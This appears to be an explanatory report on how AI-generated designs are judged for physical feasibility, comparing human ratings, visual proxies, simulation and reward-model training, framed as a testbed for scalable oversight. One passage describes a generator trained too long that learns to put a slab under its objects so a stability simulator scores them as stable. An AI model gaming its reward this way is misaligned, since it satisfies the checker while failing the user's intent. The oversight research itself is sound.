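# Human judgment and physical verification of AI-generated designs

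## Looking feasible and being feasible

AI models now generate designs for houses, bicycles, machine parts and computer chips, and somebody has to decide which of those designs would work, often from only a picture or a short description. A floor joist, one of the parallel beams that hold up a floor, is hard to judge from a picture. *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a sag limit to AI-generated house frames. Under that limit, a joist 38 millimetres wide and 235 deep, a standard size of lumber, passes at a length of 3.5 metres and fails at 4.5, but the two look the same in a rendering of the house. The longer joist would probably not break, but the floor fails because the joist would sag more under a standard load than the limit permits.

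A design is feasible if, once built, it would meet its physical, functional and legal requirements. Its perceived feasibility is how feasible people judge it to be from the material in front of them. The two differ when the design violates a hidden constraint, which is a requirement whose violation the evaluator cannot see in that material. Whether a constraint is hidden depends on the object and on the evidence. An evaluator with a dimensioned drawing and a table of permitted spans would see at once that the joist spans too far.

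Yang and colleagues ran into this when they built their test. They started with bridges, but found that because a truss bridge's structure is visible from the outside, vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text) could read the few dimensions that mattered from a single picture and pass every check. They switched to timber houses, where cladding covers the frame. A joist with a missing end connection can fail several checks while the exterior looks almost unchanged.

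Researchers decide whether a judgment is wrong by comparing it with ground truth, the result they treat as correct. Ground truth can itself be mistaken, even when it comes from a simulator. For feasibility, it usually comes from physical verification, which means checking a design by simulation, engineering calculation or physical test instead of by opinion.

### Where a verdict can come from

Asking people for ratings is the easiest way to set up a feasibility judgment. For *CAD-Prompted Generative Models* (2024), Chong, Rayan and colleagues showed people 420 AI-generated pictures of bicycles and asked how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "the bike is feasible". In a pilot, a participant rated about 28 pictures in five minutes, or one every eleven seconds. Ten people rated every picture, so at that pace each design received a little under two minutes of attention in total. The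 raters needed no design experience, and Chong and colleagues state that they measured perceived feasibility, not actual feasibility. Professionals do not necessarily take much longer. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), five designers scored forty concepts on five criteria, including "whether the design can be realistically implemented", in about half an hour, or nine seconds per score.

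People can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a triangular wheel. Their ratings are reliable only if the picture shows what matters and the rater knows what to look for. Costs also rise with the number of ratings, and *DreamDPO* (2025), a paper on text-to-3D models, describes relying on large sets of human preferences as very expensive.

Many studies therefore use a visual proxy, a formula that replaces a person's visual judgment. Yang and colleagues render the generated frame and the target frame from five viewpoints and compare them pixel by pixel, ignoring empty background. This requires some rendering and arithmetic. The formula detects members that are visibly missing or out of place, but using it requires a reference design and the assumption that resembling the reference is what matters.

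Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, object to the assumption that similarity to a reference design shows whether a design works. A vehicle frame can overlap almost perfectly with the reference and still have a bolt pattern a millimetre off, or a tube that buckles at a quarter of its rated load. A sound frame that solves the problem differently scores lower because it doesn't match the reference. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, provide some support for the objection. They generated 800 objects, compared each one's closeness in shape to the original with how far it tipped over in simulation, and found no statistically significant correlation.

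A vision-language model can also judge designs, but it too works from appearance, and even then its judgments may not closely match people's. *TO-Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with four human reviewers. The AI put 89 percent of its scores between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and it tended to give a 3 to cantilever designs that the people had rated as poor.

An engineering proxy is a quick, early physical measure used in place of final performance. Chip designers, for example, estimate the total length of wire from the positions of the components, long before anyone has laid out the wires and computed the chip's real speed. For an object that has to stand up, a comparable proxy is whether its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. Such proxies take very little computation and catch gross faults in the one quantity they track. Designers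 who rely on them assume that the proxy and the final performance rise and fall together.

Simulation computes how the design would behave. An engineering calculation is simpler and uses a formula or a table look-up. All ten of Yang and colleagues' structural tests are calculations of this kind, run directly on the list of a house's members without simulation. The time a check takes varies widely. Li and colleagues could simulate 312,000 objects because checking whether a rigid object falls over is quick. Son and colleagues, who check stress and buckling in assembled machines, report about ten minutes per design for two attempts and 68 minutes in their longest run, including the time an AI agent spent redesigning.

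Simulation can measure quantities that a picture doesn't show, but it relies on its own model of the world. *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-designed toy-brick models by treating each connected group of bricks as one rigid body of uniform density. It does not model the grip between bricks, so a design that balances will pass even if the real build would sag or come apart. The paper calls this check necessary but not sufficient, which is roughly true of most simulations in this field.

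Finite element analysis is the standard simulation for solid parts. Software divides the part into a mesh of small pieces, each simple enough that a few equations relate the forces on it to how it deforms. Given the material, supports and loads, the software solves the equations for all the pieces together to calculate stress and deformation throughout the part. It can also calculate the part's natural frequencies and the load at which it would buckle. An engineer compares these results with limits. For one off-road vehicle frame, Son and colleagues require that stress in the tubes stay below 246.7 megapascals, that the structure near the driver's helmet move no more than 25 millimetres, and that the frame carry at least one and a half times the rollover load before buckling. The engineer also chooses the loads and supports, and a finer mesh cannot correct the errors that result if those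 are wrong.

The last check is a physical test, which involves building the design and loading it. Li and colleagues 3D-printed some of their generated objects and stood them up. A physical test takes material, time and usually a specimen for every design, so it is rare in research that compares thousands of designs. It can reveal effects that the simulation left out. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on optical and electronic devices entirely in simulation, warns that a design that passes may still be hard to fabricate or behave differently in an experiment. Even a physical test relies on the assumption that the specimen and the test conditions resemble the product in use.

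### How models produce designs, and how verdicts steer them

A diffusion model, one of the two main kinds of generative model used for these designs, makes pictures or 3D shapes. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by text or an image, until the result resembles its training examples. Different starting noise gives a different design. Li and colleagues used a generator that makes an object this way in about ten seconds.

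A language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the text can be a program that draws a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software. *RA-CAD* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to train the model on existing CAD programs to predict each token from a description of the part and the tokens before it. Running the finished program produces a solid shape.

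Neither procedure includes a step that computes whether the design would physically work. The model may have picked up a good deal about sound design from its examples, but the same process can produce a triangular wheel or a round one. Feasibility has to come from the examples or from a check afterwards.

The simplest way to use a verdict is to generate many designs and keep the ones that score best. In a variant, an AI agent gets the verdict, revises the design and tries again. Neither method changes the model.

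The other use is training. With human ratings the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps:

1. People rate or compare a sample of the model's outputs.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those ratings.
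3. They adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

Researchers use a reward model because people judge outputs slowly. Once fitted, the model can score millions of outputs that no person will look at. *DreamReward* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to 3D objects, training a reward model on human preferences and using it to tune a text-to-3D generator.

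A simulator can replace the raters. Li and colleagues had their generator produce 312,000 objects, placed each one upright on flat ground in a physics simulator, and labelled it stable if it came to rest tilted by less than 20 degrees. They then adjusted the generator towards the stable examples and away from the unstable ones. On 65 objects held out from training, the share of generated versions that stood up rose from 85 to 99 percent. *HSImul3R* (2026) applies the same approach to objects that a simulated human figure has to touch or lean on.

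The goal of the training has the same form whoever supplies the score. The developer looks for the model that maximises

average score of its designs − β × its distance from the original model

where the second term keeps the model from forgetting how to make recognisable objects, and β sets how strongly. Only the score changes. It may come from a reward model, a simulator or a visual proxy: *Ortho2CAD* (2026) rewards a model for the overlap between its solid and a reference solid. *TOOLCAD* (2026) mixes sources, adding a simple success-or-fail signal from each CAD operation to the verdict of a reward model trained on human-annotated examples. Whatever the score leaves out, the training has no direct reason to improve, and a reward model fitted to people's ratings leaves out any constraint that those people could not detect.

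### Validity, performance and what the user wanted

"Is this a good design?" combines three questions. The first is whether the design is valid, for example whether the parts do not overlap, the structure stands, or the circuit connects. The second is how well it performs, and the third is whether it is what the user wanted.

Momeni and colleagues distinguish validity from performance. On 16 open-ended design tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a valid device every time, but only two of the devices came within 5 percent of all their performance targets. A valid design is still infeasible if it misses a performance figure that the brief requires, so a count of valid designs alone can greatly overstate how often a system produces feasible ones.

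Kulits and colleagues gave AI agents 300 prompts for toy-brick models, such as a pelican riding a bicycle. They calculated each build's physical validity and separately had a vision-language model, not a person, score from pictures how well the build matched its prompt and how well designed it was. GPT-6 Astra produced valid builds for every prompt when it had tools for placing and checking bricks. Without those tools, it did so for only 40 percent of prompts, but the share of prompt details that the judge found in the pictures went only from 95 to 94 percent, and the rating from head-to-head comparisons stayed within its margin of error. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced one valid build in 300 without the tools, yet its appearance scores went up.

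Kulits and colleagues collected 4,080 judgments of design quality from 102 people, and the resulting ranking of agents matched the AI judge's on 34 of 36 pairs of agents. But the people compared builds made with the checking tools, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed the colliding bricks.

Human judgment is the right ground truth for what the user wanted, because the question is only about that judgment. A simulator can be badly misleading here. When Li and colleagues trained their generator for too long, it began to put a flat slab under its objects, which stopped them toppling. The simulator correctly counted these objects as stable, but a user who had supplied a picture of a figurine could reasonably object to getting one on a slab.

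Validity, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone thinks of a design. When a person rates whether a joist sags too far, the rating is a guess at a fact, and its accuracy should be measured. Performance depends partly on judgment, because a calculation can give the weight and stiffness of a bicycle frame, but somebody still has to decide how much added weight a gain in stiffness is worth. A single approval score combines all of these judgments, so nobody can tell from it whether a rater liked the look of a bridge or believed it would stand.

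### Why design is a useful test of oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. These methods are needed even for systems that are not superhuman. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

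If people cannot judge a piece of work, it is hard to find out how often they misjudge it or whether an aid has helped. A long policy analysis may have no better answer to compare their judgments with, but an engineering design can often be checked by calculation. A researcher can show evaluators a design without the calculation, record their opinions, and then calculate whether the design meets its requirements. This gives a count of false acceptances, meaning approvals of designs that violate a requirement, and a count of the sound designs they rejected. To test an aid such as a cutaway view or an AI-written critique, the researcher can give it to some of the evaluators and see whether their false acceptances fall.

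For the joist, a calculation makes the evaluator's opinion unnecessary. But a calculation covers only the requirements that someone has written down, with loads and limits that someone chose, and people have to judge the rest. Design is useful for oversight research because it offers many cases where the answer is available but the evaluator doesn't have it. Applying the lessons to work where no calculation exists assumes that people make similar mistakes there.

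## Experiments that compare people's judgments with simulated performance

Few studies both ask people to judge a set of designs and calculate how the same designs would perform. These studies cover boat sketches, metal brackets, 3D-printed parts and drones, and their raters were students or online workers.

### Boats drawn in twenty seconds

In *Exploring Biases between Human and Machine Generated Designs*, Lopez, Miller and Tucker took their designs from Quick, Draw!, a Google game that gives players 20 seconds to draw a named object. They trained a small generative model, Sketch-RNN, on 132,270 of the players' boat drawings and used it to generate 250 new ones. They picked 50 human and 50 machine drawings at random, all of them line drawings without shading or notes.

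The researchers recruited 1,187 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at 20 cents each. They dropped anyone who spent less than ten seconds on the instructions or failed a control question, which left 748 raters. Each rater saw one of 25 sets of eight boats, so about 30 people rated each set. Raters gave each boat two scores from 1 to 7, one for how well it would float and one for how well it would move from left to right when pushed. The first four boats had no label, and the last four each had a label naming the artist as human or computer.

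A simulation running on Unity, a game engine, tested the same 100 boats. It treated each pen line as a strip of material of constant density, so boats drawn with more line were heavier, and it pushed every boat with the same force. The speed score, up to 10, depended on how soon the boat reached the far side. The float score, from 0 to 1, depended on how high the boat's lowest point stayed in the water, and a boat that sank got 0.

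Across the 100 boats, the average rating for floating had a correlation of 0.3 with the float score, and the average rating for moving had a correlation of 0.5 with the speed score. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.) People rated the machine's boats higher for floating than the players' boats, with averages of 5.12 and 4.40, and the machine's boats also scored slightly higher in the simulator. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the results support using human raters to evaluate how well roughly sketched designs would function.

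The data provide limited evidence, mainly because no boat sank. Float scores averaged 0.905 for the machine's boats and 0.896 for the players', with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.02. A single zero in a group of fifty boats would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.12, so no boat scored zero. The machine's boats, described in the paper as more likely to float, only floated slightly higher on average. Because all hundred boats that the raters ranked could float, the experiment cannot measure false acceptances.

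The narrow range of scores also means that a correlation of 0.3 may understate how well the raters could judge more varied designs. People who could easily tell a boat that floats from one that sinks may still be unable to rank boats whose float scores differ by two hundredths.

The 0.5 correlation for speed has a different weakness. Every boat got the same push, and its mass depended on the total length of its lines, so sparse drawings tended to make fast boats. A rater who preferred clean drawings could have scored well without thinking about drag or buoyancy. Part of each correlation also comes from the gap between the human and machine groups, which a rater could have told apart by drawing style. Lopez and colleagues checked their simulator on one boat. Doubling its mass made it sit lower and move more slowly, and doubling its dimensions did the reverse. These checks confirm that the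 simulated boat responds to mass and size in the expected direction, but they don't show whether a pen line is a fair model of a hull.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation is easier to judge as a choice between two designs. Take two boats at random. How often does the one with the higher average rating also have the higher simulated score? If ratings and scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and a straight line plus random scatter links them, the answer depends only on the correlation r:

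probability of ordering a pair correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from two differences between the boats, one in their ratings and one in their simulated scores. These differences also have correlation r, and people order the pair correctly when both have the same sign. The differences behave like the shadows that an arrow pointing in a random direction casts on two lines that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The shadows have opposite signs only when the arrow points into one of two wedges, each of angle θ, which together make up a fraction θ/π of the full circle. The signs therefore match with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is the same as the formula above.

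A correlation of 0.3 between people's judgments and simulated performance corresponds to ranking 60 percent of pairs of boats correctly, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 67 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent. Ranking 75 percent correctly requires a correlation of about 0.7, and 90 percent requires 0.95. The correlations are uncertain because there were only 100 boats. The 95 percent interval for floating is about 0.11 to 0.47, or roughly 54 to 66 percent of pairs, and the interval for moving is 0.34 to 0.63, or roughly 61 to 72 percent.

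These figures describe the average verdict of about 30 people, and one person would do worse. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement between raters and so raises the correlation with anything the raters dimly perceive in common. If s² is the variance in ratings that comes from differences between boats, e² the variance that comes from differences between raters, and n the number of raters, then

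correlation for one rater = correlation for the average × √[(s² + e²/n) / (s² + e²)]

If raters contributed three times as much variance as boats, for example, the square root for 30 raters would be 0.52. The correlation would fall from 0.3 to 0.16 for floating and from 0.5 to 0.26 for moving, and a single rater would order about 55 and 58 percent of pairs correctly, respectively. How well the published correlations apply to an oversight process therefore depends on whether thirty people or one person looks at each design.

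Lopez and colleagues also asked people to rate their own understanding of why boats float. Those who rated themselves higher gave the boats higher scores, by about 0.06 of a standard deviation for each point on the seven-point self-rating, and older people also scored the boats higher. These results do not show whether knowledge improves judgment, because higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. Testing that would require computing the correlation between scores and simulated performance separately for people who knew more and people who knew less. The survey also asked which law explains why boats float. About 72 percent chose buoyancy, and a right answer made no detectable difference to how people scored the unlabelled boats.

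The paper reports that people thought boats less functional when a label named the artist. It bases this on a regression intercept of −2.29, which is the model's prediction when every other variable equals zero. Those variables include the rater's age and the boat's average unlabelled rating, which cannot go below 1, so the intercept does not apply to any real rater or boat. The raw averages changed little. With labels, the average rating for floating fell from 5.12 to 5.04 for the machine's boats and from 4.40 to 4.12 for the players' boats, and the ratings for moving fell by 0.04 and 0.21 respectively. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that even these small drops could come from fatigue or order, because the labelled boats always came last.

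### Brackets, and mistakes that people share

Averaging people's judgments helps when they make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Burnap, Ren and colleagues found in *When Crowdsourcing Fails* that shared mistakes are common even on a simple mechanical question.

Researchers drew eight load-bearing brackets, each with the same amount of material in a different layout, and used structural-analysis software to compute how far each would deform under the same vertical load. They rescaled the results to run from 1 to 5. Then 181 people from Mechanical Turk looked at all eight brackets together for at least 20 seconds and rated the strength of each one from "very weak" to "very strong". The task tested intuitive physics, the untaught sense of how objects respond to forces. Participants could see the layout of each bracket, so the difficulty was in working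 out how strong that layout would make it.

The crowd's average rating had a mean squared error of 1.0, or a typical miss of one point on a five-point scale. If the true scores were evenly spaced, someone who answered 3 every time would have a mean squared error of 1.7. The crowd therefore had some ability to judge the brackets, but it was limited.

Burnap and colleagues had hoped to do better by identifying the experts in the crowd without using the right answers. They assumed that people who understand a problem give answers close to the truth, and therefore close to each other, while the answers of people who don't understand it are scattered. Their statistical model estimated each person's expertise from the pattern of ratings and gave more weight to the apparent experts. The method worked well in simulated crowds of 60 raters when they included enough experts, but with the real crowd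 it raised the error from 1.0 to 1.7.

The reason became clear when the researchers sorted people into five clusters by the similarity of their eight answers. One cluster had an error of 0.54, about half that of the whole crowd, so some people could judge the brackets well. The other four had errors of 1.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 6.0, and their members agreed with each other much as the experts did. An error of 6.0 is far worse than guessing; ranking evenly spaced brackets exactly backwards would give an error of 6.9. A method that looks for consistency cannot distinguish consistent experts from consistent non-experts.

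Removing the four wrong clusters did not help either. The error of the plain average rose to 1.2, apparently because those raters' mistakes had been cancelling out other people's. Adding ten imaginary raters with perfect answers to the original 181 let the model find the right group, but this has little practical use, because a researcher who had ten perfect raters could rely on them alone.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question. The software measured "strength" by how much a bracket deformed, a property engineers would call stiffness. A bracket can bend a lot without breaking, so a rater who took "strong" to mean "hard to break" was judging something the software had not computed. Wording cannot easily explain why one cluster of raters ranked the brackets in nearly the reverse of the computed order, unless they misread the scale.

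This result matters for interpreting any rating study, because raters reached several different consensuses about the brackets and only one was right. Lopez and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.81 (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure) among their boat raters and take it as a sign of consensus. Consensus is useful, but it does not show that the ratings are accurate.

### Engineering students against the crowd

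In *Wisdom of Micro-Crowds in Evaluating Solutions to Esoteric Engineering Problems*, Gecer Ulu, Messersmith and colleagues gave the same eight brackets to 15 mechanical engineering graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. They added three 3D printing tasks, in which raters saw an object in six orientations and judged how much support material (the scaffolding a printer lays down under overhanging parts) it would need or how good its surface would be where supports had touched it. The researchers computed the true answers from the geometry. They compared the students with the 181 people who had rated the brackets in the earlier study and, for the printing tasks, with new groups of 100 people from Mechanical Turk.

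The students were much more accurate than the online crowd. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was off by 0.20 on the brackets, compared with 0.34 for the crowd. On the printing tasks, the students were off by 0.11 to 0.20 and the crowd by 0.40 to 0.44.

Errors of 0.40 and above are suspiciously high. If the six true scores were evenly spread, a person who chose the middle of the scale every time would have an error of about 0.34. A crowd that does worse than that has probably misunderstood the question. Gecer Ulu and colleagues say that all the tasks required raters to know the terminology, and people who have never used a 3D printer may not know what support material is, or that it spoils a surface. The online crowd's results in these tasks therefore depend at least partly on how well the raters knew the terms.

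The gap on the brackets may also come partly from how people use a rating scale. Burnap and colleagues stretched each person's ratings to fill the range from 1 to 5, and their crowd's error then works out to about 0.25 of the scale. That is still worse than the students' 0.20, but by a much smaller margin.

Even the students varied widely. When the researchers combined the 15 answers with a statistical model like the one that had failed on the online crowd, the group estimate beat 13 or 14 of the 15 students on every task, and it reduced the error on the brackets to 0.17. The model assumes that people who agree with each other are knowledgeable, which seems to hold better among people who share some training. The researchers tried smaller groups on only one task, where random groups of five students gave estimates that were nearly as good but less dependable.

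Gecer Ulu and colleagues argue that the students can represent engineers because they already had engineering degrees and experience from internships and possibly full-time jobs. This argument is reasonable but limited, because judging a bracket from an unfamiliar set of eight is different from judging the kind of part one has designed for twenty years, and a practising engineer would normally run the calculation. The experiment supports the modest claim that some technical training considerably reduces the error of unaided judgment, but that the average trained person's answer still differs noticeably from the computed one.

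### Choosing drones from pictures, numbers or both

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked participants to choose designs instead of rating them, and varied what participants could see. All 156 were students at one US university. Of these, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course.

Each participant had three briefs. One asked for a drone to monitor wildfires for a fire department. The drone had to hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kilograms of equipment, climb quickly and stay steady in a cross-wind. Across the three briefs, the participant had to pick the best of 2, 8 and 16 drones. A generative AI system had designed all the drones by combining off-the-shelf components. People saw the same drones in three forms: an interactive 3D rendering, a table and chart of simulated performance, and both together. The table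 gave hover time, range, weight, top speed, battery voltage, cost and maximum lift.

To decide which drone was best, Xu and colleagues used a standard ranking method called TOPSIS. It sets up an ideal option, with the best value on every measure, and a worst option, with the poorest. Each candidate then gets the score

distance from the worst / (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal)

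and the highest score wins. The measures were hover time, maximum lift, effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight) and cost, all with equal weight.

The table below gives the share of responses in which participants picked the best drone, and the share in which they picked a conventional one. Xu and colleagues call a drone conventional if it is symmetrical about its centre and its body and propellers are all on one level. The percentages imply 160 responses, four more than the number of participants, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the findings.

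| | Picture only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best of 2 (chance: 50%) | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| Picked the best of 8 (chance: 13%) | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| Picked the best of 16 (chance: 6%) | 1% | 41% | 24% |
| Picked a conventional design (1 of the 2) | 89% | 3% | 36% |
| Picked a conventional design (3 of the 8) | 82% | 34% | 44% |
| Picked a conventional design (5 of the 16) | 89% | 11% | 46% |

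With pictures alone, people did far worse than chance. They picked the best of the eight drones twice in 160 responses, while random picking would have found it about 20 times. To score so far below chance, they must have been following some cue that led them away from the best drone. The lower half of the table shows that this cue was conventional design. People overwhelmingly chose conventional drones, but the best drone in all three tasks was unconventional.

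The below-chance figures are less general than they look, because the same preference for familiar designs would have made the participants seem like excellent judges if the best drones had been symmetrical hexacopters. The experiment shows that the preference is strong and misled people in these three tasks. How often it misleads people in general depends on how often a generator's unusual designs are better, and three tasks are too few to establish that.

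People chose the best drone less often when they saw the numbers with a picture (third column) than when they saw the numbers alone (second column). In the two-drone task, 155 responses favoured the better drone based on the numbers alone, and 55 of those switched to the other drone when the picture was added. The better drone hovered for 429 seconds compared with 212, lifted 50 kilograms compared with 27, flew farther and faster, and cost 657 dollars compared with 845. Its only disadvantages were that it was 160 grams heavier and its propellers sat on a different level from its body.

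In the 16-drone task, 14 of the 66 people who had chosen the best drone and 21 of the 38 who had chosen a lopsided quadcopter switched to the same symmetrical hexacopter. Of the five conventional drones, it was the cheapest and hovered the longest. People apparently used the picture to narrow the list and still used the numbers to choose from what was left. One participant described picking the best statistics "among the designs that look reasonable".

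Flying experience did not appear to stop people from being swayed by a drone's looks. The reported statistics for the two-drone task imply that 27 of the 29 hobbyists chose the better drone from numbers alone, and 17 did so when a picture was added. Among the 127 engineering students, the figures were 124 and 84. The hobbyists were, if anything, slightly more likely to abandon the better but odd-looking drone after seeing the picture, though a group of 29 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

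### Did the picture mislead people or inform them?

Xu and colleagues are right to leave open what the drop in accuracy means. They measured accuracy as agreement with a formula, and the table in the numbers condition listed hover time, maximum lift and cost, which are all inputs to that formula. The remaining input, effective lift, takes one subtraction. People with the numbers could nearly read off the answer, while people with only the picture had to guess quantities such as price and battery life from a shape. It was therefore almost certain that people would score higher on this measure with numbers than with pictures.

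The formula's weights also affect which choices count as errors, at least in the larger tasks. The formula's best drone of the 16 cost 1,584 dollars and could lift 241 kilograms, while the popular hexacopter cost 806 dollars and could lift 154. A person who cared more about price than spare lift could choose the hexacopter without misreading anything. The formula also nearly counts lift twice, because effective lift is maximum lift minus a few kilograms. Some of the "errors" with 8 and 16 options are therefore differences in preference, which weakens the paper's further suggestion that having more options overwhelmed people. The tasks also differed in their briefs and drones, and Xu and colleagues note that they did not vary the number of options separately.

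The two-drone task doesn't have this problem, since the better drone won on all four measures and no set of weights could reverse the order. But it can't rule out that the picture revealed a real fault. The instructions warned participants that the designs might not work in real life and told them to consider factors that the simulation had left out. The wildfire brief required steadiness in a cross-wind, which no figure in the table measured. Some participants cited such factors. One thought that large asymmetry would make maintenance harder and more expensive because of specialised parts, and another that symmetrical drones would be easier to manufacture. Another conceded that a drone had the best statistics but added, "I don't think it would actually work in real life."

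These worries are sensible, and some may be correct, but people would also give these reasons to justify a dislike of strange-looking machines. One participant ruled out three asymmetrical drones because symmetry has "a big impact on the hover time", though there was no need to guess if the simulated hover time was available. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the worries were correct or just justified a dislike, and the choices alone cannot settle it. A test would involve flying a few of the rejected drones, or simulating them in gusts, to see whether they fail more often than the conventional ones. Until then, the safest reading is that a picture can lead a large minority of technically trained people to reject a drone despite a complete set of favourable figures, and that nobody has checked their reasons.

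If seeing a picture of the design biases evaluators, they should see the simulator's numbers first or without the picture. But if the picture gives them useful information, hiding it would remove the only protection against whatever the simulator omits.

### Ratings without a simulation

A study by Chong and colleagues shows how much researchers can conclude without a simulation. They had people rate 420 bicycle pictures to test a way of steering an image generator. For each of 15 written requests, software searched 4,800 computer-drawn bicycles for the closest match and gave that image to the generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, along with the text. The researchers tried five settings for how strongly the image should guide the result, from 0.35 to 1, and two settings without a guiding image.

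People found the bicycles produced with guidance more feasible. Even the weakest setting raised the ratings, which peaked at 0.83 before dropping at full strength. This is a sound finding about how people judge pictures, and it may be enough for early design, when a team is looking for ideas worth pursuing. But the paper also suggests that a maker would be more likely to be able to turn the designs in such images directly into a physical product. The ratings cannot support that claim, because nothing in the study connects them to how a bicycle would perform when ridden.

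The same people also rated how novel each bicycle was, and these ratings had a rank correlation of −0.73 with their feasibility ratings. By the pair-ordering formula, the bicycle that people thought more feasible was also the one they thought less novel in roughly three out of four pairs. An image generator's more inventive bicycles may really be worse, and some certainly are, such as those with triangular wheels. Or people may treat unfamiliarity itself as a sign that something won't work, as at least some of the drone participants seem to have done. Guiding the generator with images of ordinary bicycles would raise the feasibility ratings in either case. Testing which explanation is right would require a set of designs that includes some strange but sound ones, and a calculation to identify them.

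Ma, McComb and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, report a similar trade-off for written ideas. Two experts in design theory scored solutions to 12 problems, including a lightweight exercise device for travellers and a measuring cup for blind people. Some solutions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and some from online workers. On average, GPT-3's ideas scored higher for feasibility and usefulness, and the workers' ideas scored higher for novelty. The feasibility scale ran from 0, if the necessary technology does not exist, to 2, if someone could implement the idea as described. That is a reasonable test for a short written idea, but a much weaker one than a finished design has to meet, because a device that uses only existing technology can still break in use.

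When a design's performance hasn't been calculated, people's judgments of it can only be checked against other people's. Gecer Ulu and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from brackets to concept sketches. They asked 15 people with a background in mechanical design or product development to rate 114 concepts, including devices for shelling peanuts without electricity, on feasibility and three other qualities. They then compared the ratings with those of two trained experts. The group's average differed from the experts' scores by 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, a larger gap than the engineering students had on the brackets. Gecer Ulu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the raters or the experts were at fault. They could have told with the brackets, because the software had computed how far each one would bend.

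Adding the missing calculation afterwards is also difficult, because a picture of a bicycle doesn't specify the tube thickness, alloy or welds. Anyone simulating one of the 420 pictures would have to make up these details, and the same picture could pass or fail depending on what they chose.

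## Building designs: appearance against structural rules

DreamHouse, a timber-house benchmark built by Yang and colleagues, contains 26,543 houses in 13 styles, each with 133 to 1,548 structural members. A vision-language model gets five pictures of a house and writes a program that places every joist, stud and rafter in Blender, a 3D modelling package. In half the tasks the pictures show the bare frame, and in the other half cladding covers it.

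Software then tests the frame and returns a list of faults, such as a 7-metre gap between posts where the rules allow 3. The model can correct its program and try again several times. The same tests decide the final result, so the published pass rates describe frames that the models had a chance to repair using feedback from those tests.

### The structural tests

The load-path test establishes whether every member connects to the ground, directly or through other members:

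1. The software draws the smallest upright box that contains each member.
2. It treats two members as touching if their boxes overlap or lie within 5 centimetres of each other.
3. It marks a member as supported if its lowest point is less than 10 centimetres above the ground.
4. It marks everything that touches a supported member, and repeats this until no new members qualify.

A frame passes if every member ends up marked. This check catches a floating beam, but it ignores forces, so a frame with a thin post under a heavy roof passes. A sloping rafter's bounding box is also mostly empty, and the check counts any member inside that box as touching the rafter, even if there is a gap between them.

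The software looks up the permitted span of each joist and rafter in the tables of the International Residential Code, a model code for US houses, and allows 3 percent extra. Joists must be 406 or 610 millimetres apart, within a tolerance of 50 millimetres, and timber must come in standard sizes. Every stud and rafter needs something attached near both ends, because a rafter with a free end can rotate under load. Long raised beams need a support at least every 3 metres. For the roof, the software divides the floor area into one-metre squares and counts how many have a rafter above them.

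As the paper's formulas define them, two of its ten tests are redundant. The "stability score" is the share of members with a path to the ground, and a frame needs 100 percent, so this test repeats the load-path test. One roof test requires rafters over at least 70 percent of the squares, and another allows at most 20 percent to be uncovered, so any frame that passes the second also passes the first. The caption of the main results table, however, refers to 16 tests, so it is unclear exactly what a "pass" required.

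### A joist that bends too far

The deflection test is the only one that calculates how a member responds to a load. It treats a joist as a beam resting on a support at each end, with the load spread evenly along it. The joist sags most in the middle, by

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI), where I = bh³/12

Here w is the load per metre, L is the length between supports, and E is the stiffness of the wood. I measures how much the cross-section's shape resists bending, and depends on the joist's width b and depth h. Yang and colleagues use a load of 1,900 newtons per metre and a stiffness of 12 gigapascals. For a joist 38 millimetres wide and 235 deep, I is 0.038 × 0.235³ / 12, or about 0.0000411 m⁴. The joist may sag by up to 1/360 of its length, plus a tolerance of 8 percent.

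| Length | Sag | Limit | Limit with tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m | 10.5 mm | 10.6 mm | 11.4 mm | Pass |
| 4.0 m | 12.8 mm | 11.1 mm | 12.0 mm | Fail |

An extra 20 centimetres makes the joist fail because sag grows with the fourth power of length, while the allowed sag grows only in proportion to length. The joist reaches the limit at 3.81 metres, or at 3.91 metres with the tolerance. Depth matters almost as much as length. The maximum span under the basic limit is proportional to depth, so the next standard size up, 286 millimetres deep, could span 4.64 metres.

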